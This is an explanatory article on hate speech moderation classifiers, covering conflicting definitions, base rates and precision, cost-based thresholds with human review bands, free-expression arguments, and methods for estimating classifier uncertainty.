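# Using classifier confidence in hate speech moderation, and what it means for free expression

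## Hate speech, automated classifiers and their two kinds of error

Hate speech is expression that attacks people, or incites hatred against them, because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Most large social media platforms forbid it. Users post far more than any staff could read, so the companies detect hate speech with classifiers, which are programs that sort posts into categories, here "hate speech" and "not hate speech". A classifier can err by removing a post that did not break the rule (a wrongful removal, or false positive) or by leaving up one that did (missed hate speech, or false negative). One proposal for reducing the harm from both errors is to have the classifier produce a confidence score, so that it handles clear cases automatically and people review the doubtful ones.

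### One post, three labels

Whether a removal was wrongful depends on the rule applied, and many different rules exist. The United Nations notes in *Understanding hate speech* that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. Its own broad working definition covers any "pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses 240,000 tweets drawn at random from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022. Three annotators (people recruited to label posts) read each tweet and marked it hateful, offensive or neutral. They were told to mark a tweet as hateful if it promoted violence, or directly attacked, abused or threatened someone over a characteristic such as gender or race. The paper gives one of these tweets, "I hate women" (translated from Portuguese), as an example of a hateful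 tweet.

On Facebook the answer has changed. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also protects sex and gender. Earlier versions banned "expressions of hate" about a protected group and gave "I hate" as an example. The current list of banned content has no such entry, but still covers dehumanising comparisons, slurs, insults about character or intellect, calls for exclusion, and statements that a group makes the speaker sick. Under that list the post stays up, though a cautious reviewer might hesitate because the policy's opening rationale mentions "expressions of contempt or disgust".

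Criminal law has a higher threshold still. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) makes it an offence to wilfully promote hatred against an identifiable group, including one identified by sex, other than in private conversation. It defines hatred as "an emotion of an intense and extreme nature", and a statement does not qualify solely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". This is the law after the Combatting Hate Act, which took effect on 18 July 2026, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada's stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026). A three-word statement of the speaker's own feelings would be a very weak case for prosecution. In England and Wales, the part of the *Public Order Act 1986* on religion and sexual orientation requires threatening words and an intention to stir up hatred, and it does not cover hatred of women.

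So the same post is hateful in the dataset, apparently permitted on Facebook, and almost certainly lawful in Canada.

Definitions also differ over who counts as a target. The HateDay annotators marked "Greens are vermin" as hateful. Meta's strictest tier forbids comparing people to vermin only when the target is a protected group, and supporters of a political party are not one. Political hate made up as much as 66% of all the hate in the German sample, so a classifier that learned from those labels would flag a good deal of speech that Meta allows.

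Such mismatches are common. *HatePRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared the laws of 14 countries, the rules of 14 platforms and a set of research datasets. Only 16% of the dataset papers were consistent with national regulation, and 8% with the rules of the platform that supplied the data. Of the 135 datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 23 had no reported definition.

There is also some evidence that different definitions of hate speech produce similar verdicts. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 apply six written definitions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a test set of harmful requests to chatbots. The verdicts on hate speech differed in only 3 to 20 cases per 1,000, compared with 209 to 587 for non-violent crime. But HarmBench has no hate speech category,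 so most of those conversations probably left little room for the verdicts to differ. The result does support the view that the definitions share a core. *xList-Hate* (2026), which compares the definitions of international bodies and platforms, also finds that they converge on hostile content aimed at a protected group. Disagreement arises in borderline cases, especially where someone repeats hateful words to report or condemn them.

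### Toxicity is a broader label

Many of the experiments on classifier confidence measure toxicity rather than hate speech. The best-known toxicity scorer is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Its home page, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. "Stop spewing rubbish, fool", which the HateDay annotators marked as offensive but not hateful, fits that definition but attacks nobody for a protected characteristic. A calmly worded argument that some ethnic group should lose the vote breaks Meta's rule on political exclusion, even though it contains no rude words.

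Perspective has a separate "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech, and Tonneau and colleagues used it in their tests. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop working after 31 December 2026. Its scores and definition of toxicity will remain in a large body of research, but findings about toxicity apply only partly to hate speech.

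### From text to score to action

The earliest automated filters were lists of forbidden words. A 2026 series by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) traces automated moderation from spam filters and keyword blacklists to 2017, when Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist content as "fairly recent", and then to 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators and platforms relied much more on automation. A word list is simple to understand but easy to evade. It flags people who quote a slur to complain about it, and it misses hatred expressed in ordinary words.

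The next generation consisted of fine-tuned language models. Engineers start with a neural network that has already learned general patterns from a large quantity of text, then train it further on posts that people have labelled. To score a new post, the software does the following:

1. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers.
2. The network combines these lists layer by layer, so that the numbers for "kill" come out differently in "kill them" and "kill the lights".
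3. A final layer reduces everything to a single number, z, which can be any size.
4. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 3 gives about 0.95.

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until posts labeled "hateful" score near 1 and the others near 0. The score therefore reflects whatever definition of hate speech the annotators used. This process does not guarantee that 95 of every 100 posts scoring 0.95 are hateful, even though the score looks like a probability.

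Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts without asking a person. If the threshold is 0.9, the system removes a post that scores 0.91 and leaves up one that scores 0.89. The threshold is a policy choice, and a platform can change it in a minute without retraining the model. Discourse, which makes forum software, has a plug-in that sends posts to Perspective and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by each forum's administrators. The documentation describes the default thresholds as "reasonably high" and warns that friendly swearing crosses them more easily under the standard toxicity model.

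Fine-tuned models still rely heavily on individual words. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such model, ToxicBERT, flags a joking threat to kill someone over a pile of dirty dishes as toxic and threatening. It also argues more broadly that platform rules often depend on what the speaker meant, while most classifiers receive only a short text. Of the 42 dataset papers it reviewed, 20 mentioned intent in the labelling instructions and 15 gave annotators any surrounding context.

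An operator can also give a large language model the written policy and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. When the policy changes, as Meta's did on "I hate", the operator edits the text rather than collecting thousands of new labels. This should narrow the gap between the rule in the dataset and the rule on the platform, but it doesn't supply missing facts about intent. In HateDay, two large language models did worse than the best fine-tuned classifiers. However, both were small models from 2024, and the prompt asked only whether a tweet was hateful or non-hateful, so the comparison is weak evidence about how today's much larger models would do with a full policy.

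### A million posts

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts in a day and 5,000 of them are hateful. The base rate, the share of posts that break the rule, is 0.5%. The classifier finds 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

It removes 4,000 hateful posts and misses 1,000. The other 995,000 posts are innocent, and 1% of them is 9,950, so the platform removes 13,950 posts in all. Two measures describe the outcome:

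- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system found: 4,000 / 5,000 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rule: 4,000 / 13,950, or about 29%.

Seven in ten removals are mistakes, although the classifier is wrong about only one innocent post in a hundred. Innocent posts outnumber hateful ones by 199 to 1, so even this small error rate produces more wrongful removals than correct ones. Accuracy, the share of all posts handled correctly, does not reflect this problem. It is 98.9% here, while a system that removed nothing would score 99.5%.

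The base rate in the example is realistic. Tonneau and colleagues found that an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. With the same recall and 1% error rate, precision would be about 14% at Kenya's base rate, 58% at India's, and nearly 99% on a test set in which half the posts are hateful. This is one reason why classifiers that perform very well in laboratory tests do worse on live platforms.

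The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. The second row below repeats the example above, and the other rows use invented rates to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Hateful posts removed | Hateful posts missed | Innocent posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,750 | 250 | 49,750 | 9% | 95% |
| Middle | 4,000 | 1,000 | 9,950 | 29% | 80% |
| High | 2,500 | 2,500 | 995 | 72% | 50% |
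| Very high | 1,000 | 4,000 | about 100 | 91% | 20% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high avoids 8,955 wrongful removals but leaves up another 1,500 hateful posts. Every post removed at the higher threshold would also be removed at the lower one, so raising the threshold can never increase wrongful removals or reduce the amount of hate speech missed. The number of wrongful removals avoided for each additional hateful post missed depends on the classifier.

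The trade-off between precision and recall was worse on real tweets than in the table. The best public model for each of the twelve HateDay samples had no threshold at which both exceeded 50%. Even a very high threshold did not reliably isolate hateful tweets. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, an average of 32.3% were offensive but not hateful, and in five samples, including English, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top. Other high-scoring tweets were mentions of hate speech, such as "was it the political scientist saying that Ukrainians are 'subhumans'?" The models tested were publicly available in August 2024. Platforms have private models that can also use a user's history and the surrounding conversation, and those may do better.

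### Who loses by each error

A wrongful removal silences someone who followed the rules, possibly a member of the group the rule exists to protect or someone recording abuses. EFF points to human rights documentation that was removed by automated systems targeting extremist content. Missed hate speech harms the people it targets and can drive them out of the discussion, which is the concern behind Perspective's definition of toxicity. Because both errors suppress speech, a platform cannot protect free expression just by removing less.

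Across a whole system, the two errors lead to over-removal (too many wrongful removals) and under-detection (too much missed hate speech), and a platform can have both problems at once. Citing leaked company documents, EFF reports that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time, while hate speech that broke Meta's own policies often went undetected. The 77 percent figure concerns terrorism rules, so it doesn't measure wrongful removals for hate speech, but it suggests that changing the threshold can do little for a classifier that performs poorly in a language. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier or help from outside it.

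Human reviewers can help with the posts a classifier is unsure about. The platform sets two thresholds instead of one. It removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and sends everything in between, the review band, to a person. Researchers call the general method selective classification, which means letting a classifier decline to decide when its confidence is low. Confidence here differs from the hatefulness score, because a post scoring 0.01 can be as clear a case as one scoring 0.99, and the doubtful posts lie in between. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) quotes a similar principle, that companies should automate removal only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes", although that principle concerns trust in the whole system and selective classification applies the test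 to each post. Reviewers' time is limited. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that, with the best public models, catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require people to read at least a tenth of everything posted, or 5.1 million English tweets a day.

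## Deciding how much each mistake costs

A platform must assign a cost to each kind of mistake before it can calculate where the two edges of the review band should lie. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, C_fn the cost of missing a hateful post, C_fp the cost of removing an innocent one, and C_h the cost of having a person review a post. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing and, for now, that the reviewer never errs. The costs need not be in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness, and notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision, so only the ratios between costs matter.

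The platform has three options, each with an expected cost:

- leave the post up: C_fn × p
- remove it: C_fp × (1 − p)
- send it to a reviewer: C_h

It should take the cheapest. If it has no reviewers, removing is cheaper than leaving when C_fp × (1 − p) < C_fn × p, which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose a wrongful removal costs 10 and a missed hateful post costs 5. The threshold for removal is then 10/(10 + 5), or about 0.67. A post with a 0.6 probability of being hateful stays up, even though it is probably hateful, because the expected cost is 3 (0.6 × 5) for leaving it up and 4 (0.4 × 10) for removing it. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

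Now add reviewers at a cost of 1 per post. Review is cheaper than leaving the post up when C_h < C_fn × p, and cheaper than removing it when C_h < C_fp × (1 − p). So a person should see the post when

C_h / C_fn < p < 1 − C_h / C_fp

which here means between 0.2 and 0.9.

| p | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 9.00 | 1 | Leave |
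| 0.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 1 | Review |
| 0.85 | 4.25 | 1.50 | 1 | Review |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.50 | 1 | Remove |

Each edge of the band depends on only one of the two errors. If the platform decides wrongful removal is twice as bad as it had thought and raises C_fp to 20, the upper edge moves from 0.9 to 0.95 and the lower edge stays at 0.2. Reviewers then have more posts to check. Without reviewers, the same change would move the single threshold from 0.67 to 0.8 and let more hate speech through.

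When both errors cost 1, the band runs from C_h to 1 − C_h. This special case is Chow's rule (1970), which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses in detail. All of these rules need p to be a true probability, which a raw classifier score may not be.

### When review is not worth its cost

Review gets less attractive as it gets more expensive, until the band disappears.

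| C_fp | C_fn | C_h | Threshold without review | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 | none |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.80 |

The band exists only while C_h is less than C_fp × C_fn / (C_fp + C_fn), a limit that appears in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011). If the two errors are given values of 10 and 5, the limit is 3.33. If C_h is higher, the platform does better to automate every decision with a single threshold. Besides wages, C_h has to include the harm a hateful post may do if it stays up while waiting for a reviewer, and the harm to moderators of reading hatred all day. *HateBuffer* (2025) aims to reduce the harm to moderators by altering hateful content before they see it.

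Reviewers also make mistakes, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the harm from those mistakes to the weight given to review. With weights of 10, 5 and 1, a reviewer who gets one post in ten wrong narrows the band of scores sent to review from 0.2–0.9 to about 0.36–0.84. At an error rate of 35%, the band closes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated the effect of reviewer error on an environmental task where the classifier alone was right 92.7% of the time. Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised accuracy to 93.6%, but a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

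Weights like 10 and 5 are hard to justify, so some researchers avoid assigning them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) instead limits how often the classifier may decline to decide. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) caps the error rates, letting its system miss up to 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flag up to 10% of innocent ones. The cap on misses is stricter because the researchers consider a miss more serious. Within those caps, they chose the thresholds that sent the fewest posts to human reviewers. But caps also imply how much each mistake counts relative to the other, and the base rate can make that ratio extreme. In the previous section's example of a million posts, a platform running at both caps would miss 250 hateful posts and wrongly flag 99,500 innocent ones, which is 398 wrongful flags for every miss.

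### Which mistake is worse

One reason to give wrongful removal more weight is the harm to the speaker. In *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, the philosopher Dietrich (2024) regards deleting an unobjectionable post as censorship of its author and a loss to everyone entitled to read it. Although private companies own the large networks, Dietrich argues that the right to free expression applies there because these networks have become a "quasi-public forum" whose terms of service work much like law.

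Political speech is particularly vulnerable to wrongful removal. Alkiviadou (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Online Hate Speech Moderation*, describes how Facebook banned the word "kalar" in Myanmar after radicals had turned it against the Rohingya. Automated tools then deleted posts condemning the radicals, and the ban also caught a word for camel. Removal can also have a chilling effect beyond the deleted post. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), wrongly classifying African-American English can reduce participation by the people who use it. One could borrow a ratio from criminal law, where Blackstone's maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating a wrongful removal as ten times as bad as a missed hateful post would put the single threshold at 10/11, or 0.91.

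Dietrich replies that a mistaken deletion is much milder than classical censorship. Software errors affect most users occasionally and arbitrarily, and those users can still express their views in other posts, whereas a censor silences a particular person or opinion. This argument is persuasive for scattered errors but much less so for Myanmar, where one rule repeatedly affected people who were arguing against extremism. Dietrich accepts that a systematically biased system comes closer to censorship.

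Alkiviadou also cites a finding that only 0.001% to 0.003% of tweets contained hate speech around the 2016 US election. Tonneau and colleagues' average of 0.7% is hundreds of times higher. Even if the low figure were right, each miss would do just as much harm. Rarity lowers p, which is already in the formula, so also reducing the harm assigned to a miss would count rarity twice.

The case for treating missed hate speech as a more serious mistake draws on Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), which Dietrich summarises. Waldron argues that people need to be sure that others recognise them as full members of society with equal rights, and that hate speech undermines this assurance even when no violence follows. Dietrich puts more emphasis on silencing. Hate speech can drive its targets out of the discussion and deprive those who do speak of credibility. There is also some evidence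 of physical harm. *Value-Sensitive Rejection of Machine Learning Predictions for Hate Speech Detection* (Lammerts, 2022) cites work by Müller and Schwarz that found a connection between anti-refugee content on Facebook and hate crimes against refugees in German municipalities.

These harms are difficult to assign to a single post, because Waldron describes a social environment and Müller and Schwarz describe a pattern across many towns. One more insult hardly changes either, while a wrongful removal takes away everything somebody was trying to say. But a threshold applies to many posts. In the previous section's table, moving from the middle threshold to the high one left up another 1,500 hateful posts a day, which could well change what members of a targeted group read. Each missed post should therefore be assigned its share of the harm from everything the threshold lets through.

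According to Dietrich, Eric Heinze holds that stable and prosperous democracies have no good reason to restrict what citizens say. On that view, C_fn is zero and removal is never justified under the formula. Few go that far. Even Matthew Kramer, a strong critic of speech restrictions, would allow a ban on targeted harassment.

Missing hate speech and wrongly flagging legitimate posts often harm the same people, so appealing to the interests of minorities doesn't settle how to weigh the two mistakes. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) notes that systems relying on toxicity scores often penalise users who recount the racism they have experienced.

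### Whether software may remove posts alone

Alkiviadou concludes that software may pick out suspect posts but should not be solely responsible for removing hate speech, because it handles context badly, its training data may be biased, and more sophisticated AI will not solve these problems. In the cost model, this means setting C_fp so high that the upper edge of the band is practically 1, so people have to check every removal. That would be 13,950 posts a day in the earlier example of a million posts, but the major networks delete millions every day.

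Dietrich thinks that reviewers cannot do this, because they tire when faced with such numbers and start to approve the software's decisions without checking them. Dietrich proposes letting the software remove posts by itself and having independent experts regularly check the whole system, using complaints and a random sample of deleted posts. The law would require the company to correct the faults they find. Dietrich admits that this would not prevent wrongful removals or give each affected user a right to human review, but argues that the alternatives are worse for free speech, since a network without automated enforcement must either restrict posting severely or let everything through. The company could also make errors less severe by moving doubtful posts down the feed instead of deleting them.

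Alkiviadou and Dietrich disagree more about C_h than about the value of speech. Alkiviadou treats human judgement as something platforms must pay for, while Dietrich treats it as something they can't buy enough of.

Dietrich is not convinced by selective classification, though it looks like a compromise. At this scale, the classifier itself has to sort the clear cases from the hard ones. If it misreads irony, it may treat an ironic post containing a familiar slur as a clear case, and no person will ever see the post. This objection is serious, and it can be tested by checking whether classifiers make fewer mistakes when their confidence is high.

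### Asking users for the prices

In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how serious each kind of mistake is, then used the results to decide when a classifier should hand over to a person. They recruited 160 people, 24 of them for a pilot. Each participant in the main survey judged 40 decisions by an invented platform, SocialNet, about real tweets. The decisions were split equally among five types: correctly flagged hate speech, correctly cleared posts, wrongful flags, missed hate speech, and cases where the platform declined to decide and left the post visible while a moderator took up to 24 hours to check it.

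Participants said whether they agreed with each decision and how strongly. Half of them could answer with any positive number, writing one twice as large if they disagreed twice as strongly. This method, magnitude estimation, provides the ratios that a cost rule needs. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to a maximum of 100, took the median for each decision, and averaged the medians for each type of decision.

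| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Innocent post cleared | +36.32 |
| Hateful post flagged | +18.15 |
| Decision declined | −4.82 |
| Innocent post flagged | −16.69 |
| Hateful post missed | −28.08 |

Participants thus rated a miss about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful flag. In the paper's discussion, Lammerts and colleagues mistakenly write the opposite, that users would rather contend with hate speech than have an innocent user punished. Lammerts interprets the same numbers correctly in an earlier thesis. Used as penalties in the formula, the three negative values give a threshold of 0.37 without review and a band from 0.17 to 0.71 with it.

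No platform should adopt those figures as they stand. "Flagged" in the main survey meant that SocialNet ranked the post lower, because the researchers had decided after the pilot that removal could be controversial. Wrongly removing a post would presumably do more harm. The examples were also uneven, since one missed post expressed a wish to rape a woman, while one wrongly flagged post was a matter-of-fact remark about an immigration meeting in Ottawa. The values come from 68 people, almost all aged between 20 and 30 and most living in South Africa or Poland.

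Lammerts and colleagues applied the values to three small classifiers, testing each on tweets from the same source as its training data and on tweets from a different source. When they counted all five values, the best policy in five of the six tests was never to decline a decision, because the rewards for correct decisions were so large that handing any to a moderator seemed wasteful. But the calculation was biased against review because it scored every declined decision at −4.82, with no separate credit for the correct verdict a moderator might reach later.

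They repeated the exercise with the rewards set to zero, so only mistakes and delays counted. On tweets from the familiar source, the classifiers now declined 20% to 32% of decisions, and accuracy on the rest rose from about 85% to about 93%. On the unfamiliar tweets, they declined at least 98% of decisions. The best classifier also changed. On the familiar tweets, the least accurate one delivered the most value, which fits the warning in *Beyond Hate* (2026) that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ greatly in their balance of over-removal and under-detection.

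This partly answers Dietrich. Confidence did help to separate easy cases from hard ones on familiar material, but on unfamiliar material the classifiers made so many confident mistakes that automation was hardly worth having. These classifiers were far weaker than the best models of 2026, but live platforms produce unfamiliar material every day.

### Who sets the prices

The company mostly decides how much weight to give each kind of mistake. It may weigh errors by the business it stands to lose, as Bachar and colleagues do, and it can change the relative weights when it likes, as Meta did when it chose to accept more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals. In either case, the company never has to consider the harm to someone who brings it little business.

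A legislature can raise C_fn, and leave C_fp unchanged, by fining the company for misses. Under Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, platforms faced fines of up to 50 million euros if they failed to remove illegal content in time, and Alkiviadou argues that such penalties encourage a "better safe than sorry" approach. In the model, if C_fn rises from 5 to 20, the single threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and the platform removes many more innocent posts. If reviewers read the doubtful posts, only the lower edge of the review band moves, from 0.2 to 0.05, and the threshold for automatic removal stays at 0.9. Fines therefore lead to over-removal mainly when the platform won't pay for reviewers.

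Both errors harm users, which is a good reason to ask them how bad each one is, but their answers differ. In the survey by Lammerts and colleagues, participants agreed closely about how bad misses were, much less about wrongful flags, and less than chance would predict about cases where the classifier declined to decide. People who built their own filters for *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) disagreed about whether to put precision ahead of recall. Which users a platform asks also matters. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), which draws on the moderation decisions of 17,280 US respondents, links gaps in who moderates to unequal protection from comments that people perceive as toxic.

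A personal filter affects only what its owner reads, so the owner should decide how much weight each kind of mistake gets. Removal affects everybody, and weights based on an average of users' preferences could leave a small group exposed to abuse that the majority hardly notices. This is an argument for some public control over the weights used for removal, or at least for making companies publish the ratio between them.

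### A slur, a joke and a threat

Even if everyone agreed on an average price, it would fit few actual posts. The prices below are invented, with review costing 1 throughout.

| Post | C_fp | C_fn | Threshold without review | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against members of a group | 10 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.90 |
| Slur that the group also uses about itself | 20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.95 |
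| Joke about a group | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.90 |

The calculation can use a different cost for each case. Elkan gives the example of a fraudulent card payment, which costs the bank the amount of the payment if approved. In moderation, the seriousness of a mistake similarly depends on the size of the post's audience. The simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) chooses posts for review by both engagement and hatefulness, and uses the logarithm of engagement so that a few viral posts do not crowd out more hateful ones with smaller audiences.

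*Harm-Asymmetric Selective Moderation*, by Mathur, Chakraborty and colleagues, tested separate confidence thresholds for different kinds of cyberbullying. The system acts without human review on revenge porn or cyberstalking only when its confidence is at least 0.995, while for slut-shaming 0.97 is enough to treat a post as low risk. When people reviewed 41% of posts, errors weighted by severity were 12.6% lower than with a single threshold and the same amount of review. This is weak evidence. The test set had only 380 posts, all labelled as some form of abuse, so the experiment could not measure the removal of innocent posts. The paper also reports that a single threshold matched the system's weighted error with people reviewing only 29% of posts. That contradicts the first comparison, because raising a single threshold to send more posts to people cannot increase the weighted error.

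A more basic obstacle is that the system must distinguish jokes from threats before it can weigh each mistake correctly, and ToxicBERT's output for the joke about dirty dishes shows how easily a classifier can confuse them. When the system can't distinguish them, the cautious choice is to use the lowest lower edge and the highest upper edge in the table, so that a person sees every post with a p between 0.02 and 0.95.

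## Getting a confidence score from a classifier

The cost rules use p, the probability that a post is hateful. The obvious estimate of p is the score from the classifier's final layer, but a score of 0.5 can mean either that the post is ambiguous or that the classifier was not trained on anything like it. Researchers therefore distinguish data uncertainty, which comes from the post or its labels and would remain even with more training data, from model uncertainty, which comes from what the classifier has not learned.

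An ambiguous joke is a case of data uncertainty. Suppose someone comments, "Typical Poles, late for their own wedding." The bride's brother could write that under the wedding photos, or a stranger could write it as an insult. People who see only the text will disagree on how to label it, and training a classifier on another 10,000 labelled jokes would not help it identify the speaker. The surrounding conversation might help, because it adds information about this particular post.

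A new coded term causes model uncertainty. Suppose forum users start calling an ethnic group "umbrellas", and one posts, "Too many umbrellas on our street." Anyone who knows the code can see that the post is hateful, but the classifier's training data are older than the code. The classifier may well give the post a score of 0.02, which looks like high confidence that it is harmless. A few hundred labelled examples could fix the problem.

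### Scores from fine-tuned classifiers

The simplest method uses the classifier's own output and needs no extra computing. Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so a post that scores 0.03 has a confidence of 0.97. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* used this method for comparison and sent every post with a confidence below 0.965 to review, which gives a review band from 0.035 to 0.965. However, a single confidence threshold always produces a band centred on 0.5. When one kind of error is worse than the other, the band usually needs to be lopsided, like the one from 0.2 to 0.9 in the earlier example. This method also doesn't help with the umbrella post.

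Monte Carlo dropout looks for hidden doubt by disturbing the network. Engineers often train networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units (say a tenth) at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They normally turn dropout off once training ends. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on:

1. The software runs the post through the network with a random tenth of the units off and records the score.
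2. It repeats this perhaps 50 times, switching off a different random tenth each time.
3. It averages the scores to get a prediction and measures their spread to get the uncertainty.

If all 50 scores are close to 0.9, the prediction does not depend on a few units. If they range from 0.2 to 0.95, the classifier has not learned to score the post consistently. The method works on any network trained with dropout, but 50 runs take about 50 times as much computing as one, which is a lot for a platform with millions of posts a day. All 50 versions come from the same training, so they can all make the same mistakes.

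A deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks, often five, each with a different random starting point. The networks tend to agree when the answer is clear from the training data and to disagree otherwise. The platform has to train, store and run every network. Hate speech classifiers usually start from the same pretrained language model, which makes the networks more alike than they should be.

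Several predictions for one post also make it possible to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The calculation uses entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. The standard formula, which Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, apply to moderation, is

H(average score) = average of H(each score) + model uncertainty

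The average on the right-hand side is the estimate of data uncertainty. Here are two invented posts, each scored by four networks:

| Post | Scores | Average score | Total entropy | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous joke | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar post | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The averages are identical, but only the unfamiliar post would be much use as a new training example.

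The two estimates are harder to separate in practice. Wawer and Chudziak note that they tend to rise and fall together, and that the formula treats all disagreement between predictors as ignorance. In moderation, disagreement can have other causes. Wawer and Chudziak gave five copies of a language model different priorities and asked them about a post complaining that "these people" had lost all sense of reality and were wrecking what others had built. The copies that put preventing harm or community norms first recommended removing the post, while those that put free expression or the law first recommended keeping it. Better training would not resolve that disagreement, and the post is also unclear about who "these people" are.

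Kristian Miok and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to hate speech detection in 2019. They argued that automatic filters should not jeopardise free speech, so the filters' decisions should come with explanations and an estimate of uncertainty. They left dropout on in neural networks, tried several ways of turning text into numbers, and plotted the results so that people could see which predictions were reliable. In 2020 they extended the method to BERT, the pretrained language model on which ToxicBERT is built. The uncertainty scores identified the less trustworthy predictions and substantially reduced the work of inspecting offending posts and relabelling data. This reduction is not evidence that fewer posts were wrongly removed, but the work established the idea of using uncertainty to decide what people should check.

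Distance-aware models try to detect unfamiliar posts in a single run. The best known is SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which dates from 2020. An ordinary network can turn a strange post into nearly the same internal numbers as a familiar one, and after that the final layer cannot tell them apart. SNGP limits how much each layer can distort distances, so that posts with different content stay apart inside the network. It also has a different final layer, which produces a variance, v, as well as the usual number z. The variance grows with the post's distance from the training posts, and the logistic function is then applied to

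z / √(1 + πv/8)

instead of to z alone. A post with a z of 3 scores 0.95 if v is 0, but only 0.79 if v is 10. Distance therefore pulls the score towards 0.5 and into the review band.

SNGP takes little more computation to run than an ordinary classifier, though engineers have to build it in before training. It detects unfamiliar language better than unfamiliar meaning. If a post is in a dialect missing from the training data, SNGP should place it far from the training posts. But "Too many umbrellas on our street" is made of ordinary English words, so SNGP may place it near harmless complaints and treat it as a clear case.

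### Scores from large language models

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the operator prompts the model to answer 1 for hate speech and 0 for anything else, they can read the probabilities of those two tokens from a single run. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.72 and "0" has 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens. The confidence score for hate speech is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9.

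The provider has to disclose the probabilities, though, and some of the newest models don't return them. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports the same problem, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did return them. A platform that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can still get the probabilities.

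Confidence stated in words is available from any model. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether a sentence contains hate speech, then to give its confidence as a whole number out of 10. This adds a few tokens to the output. But the number is also generated text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the verdict.

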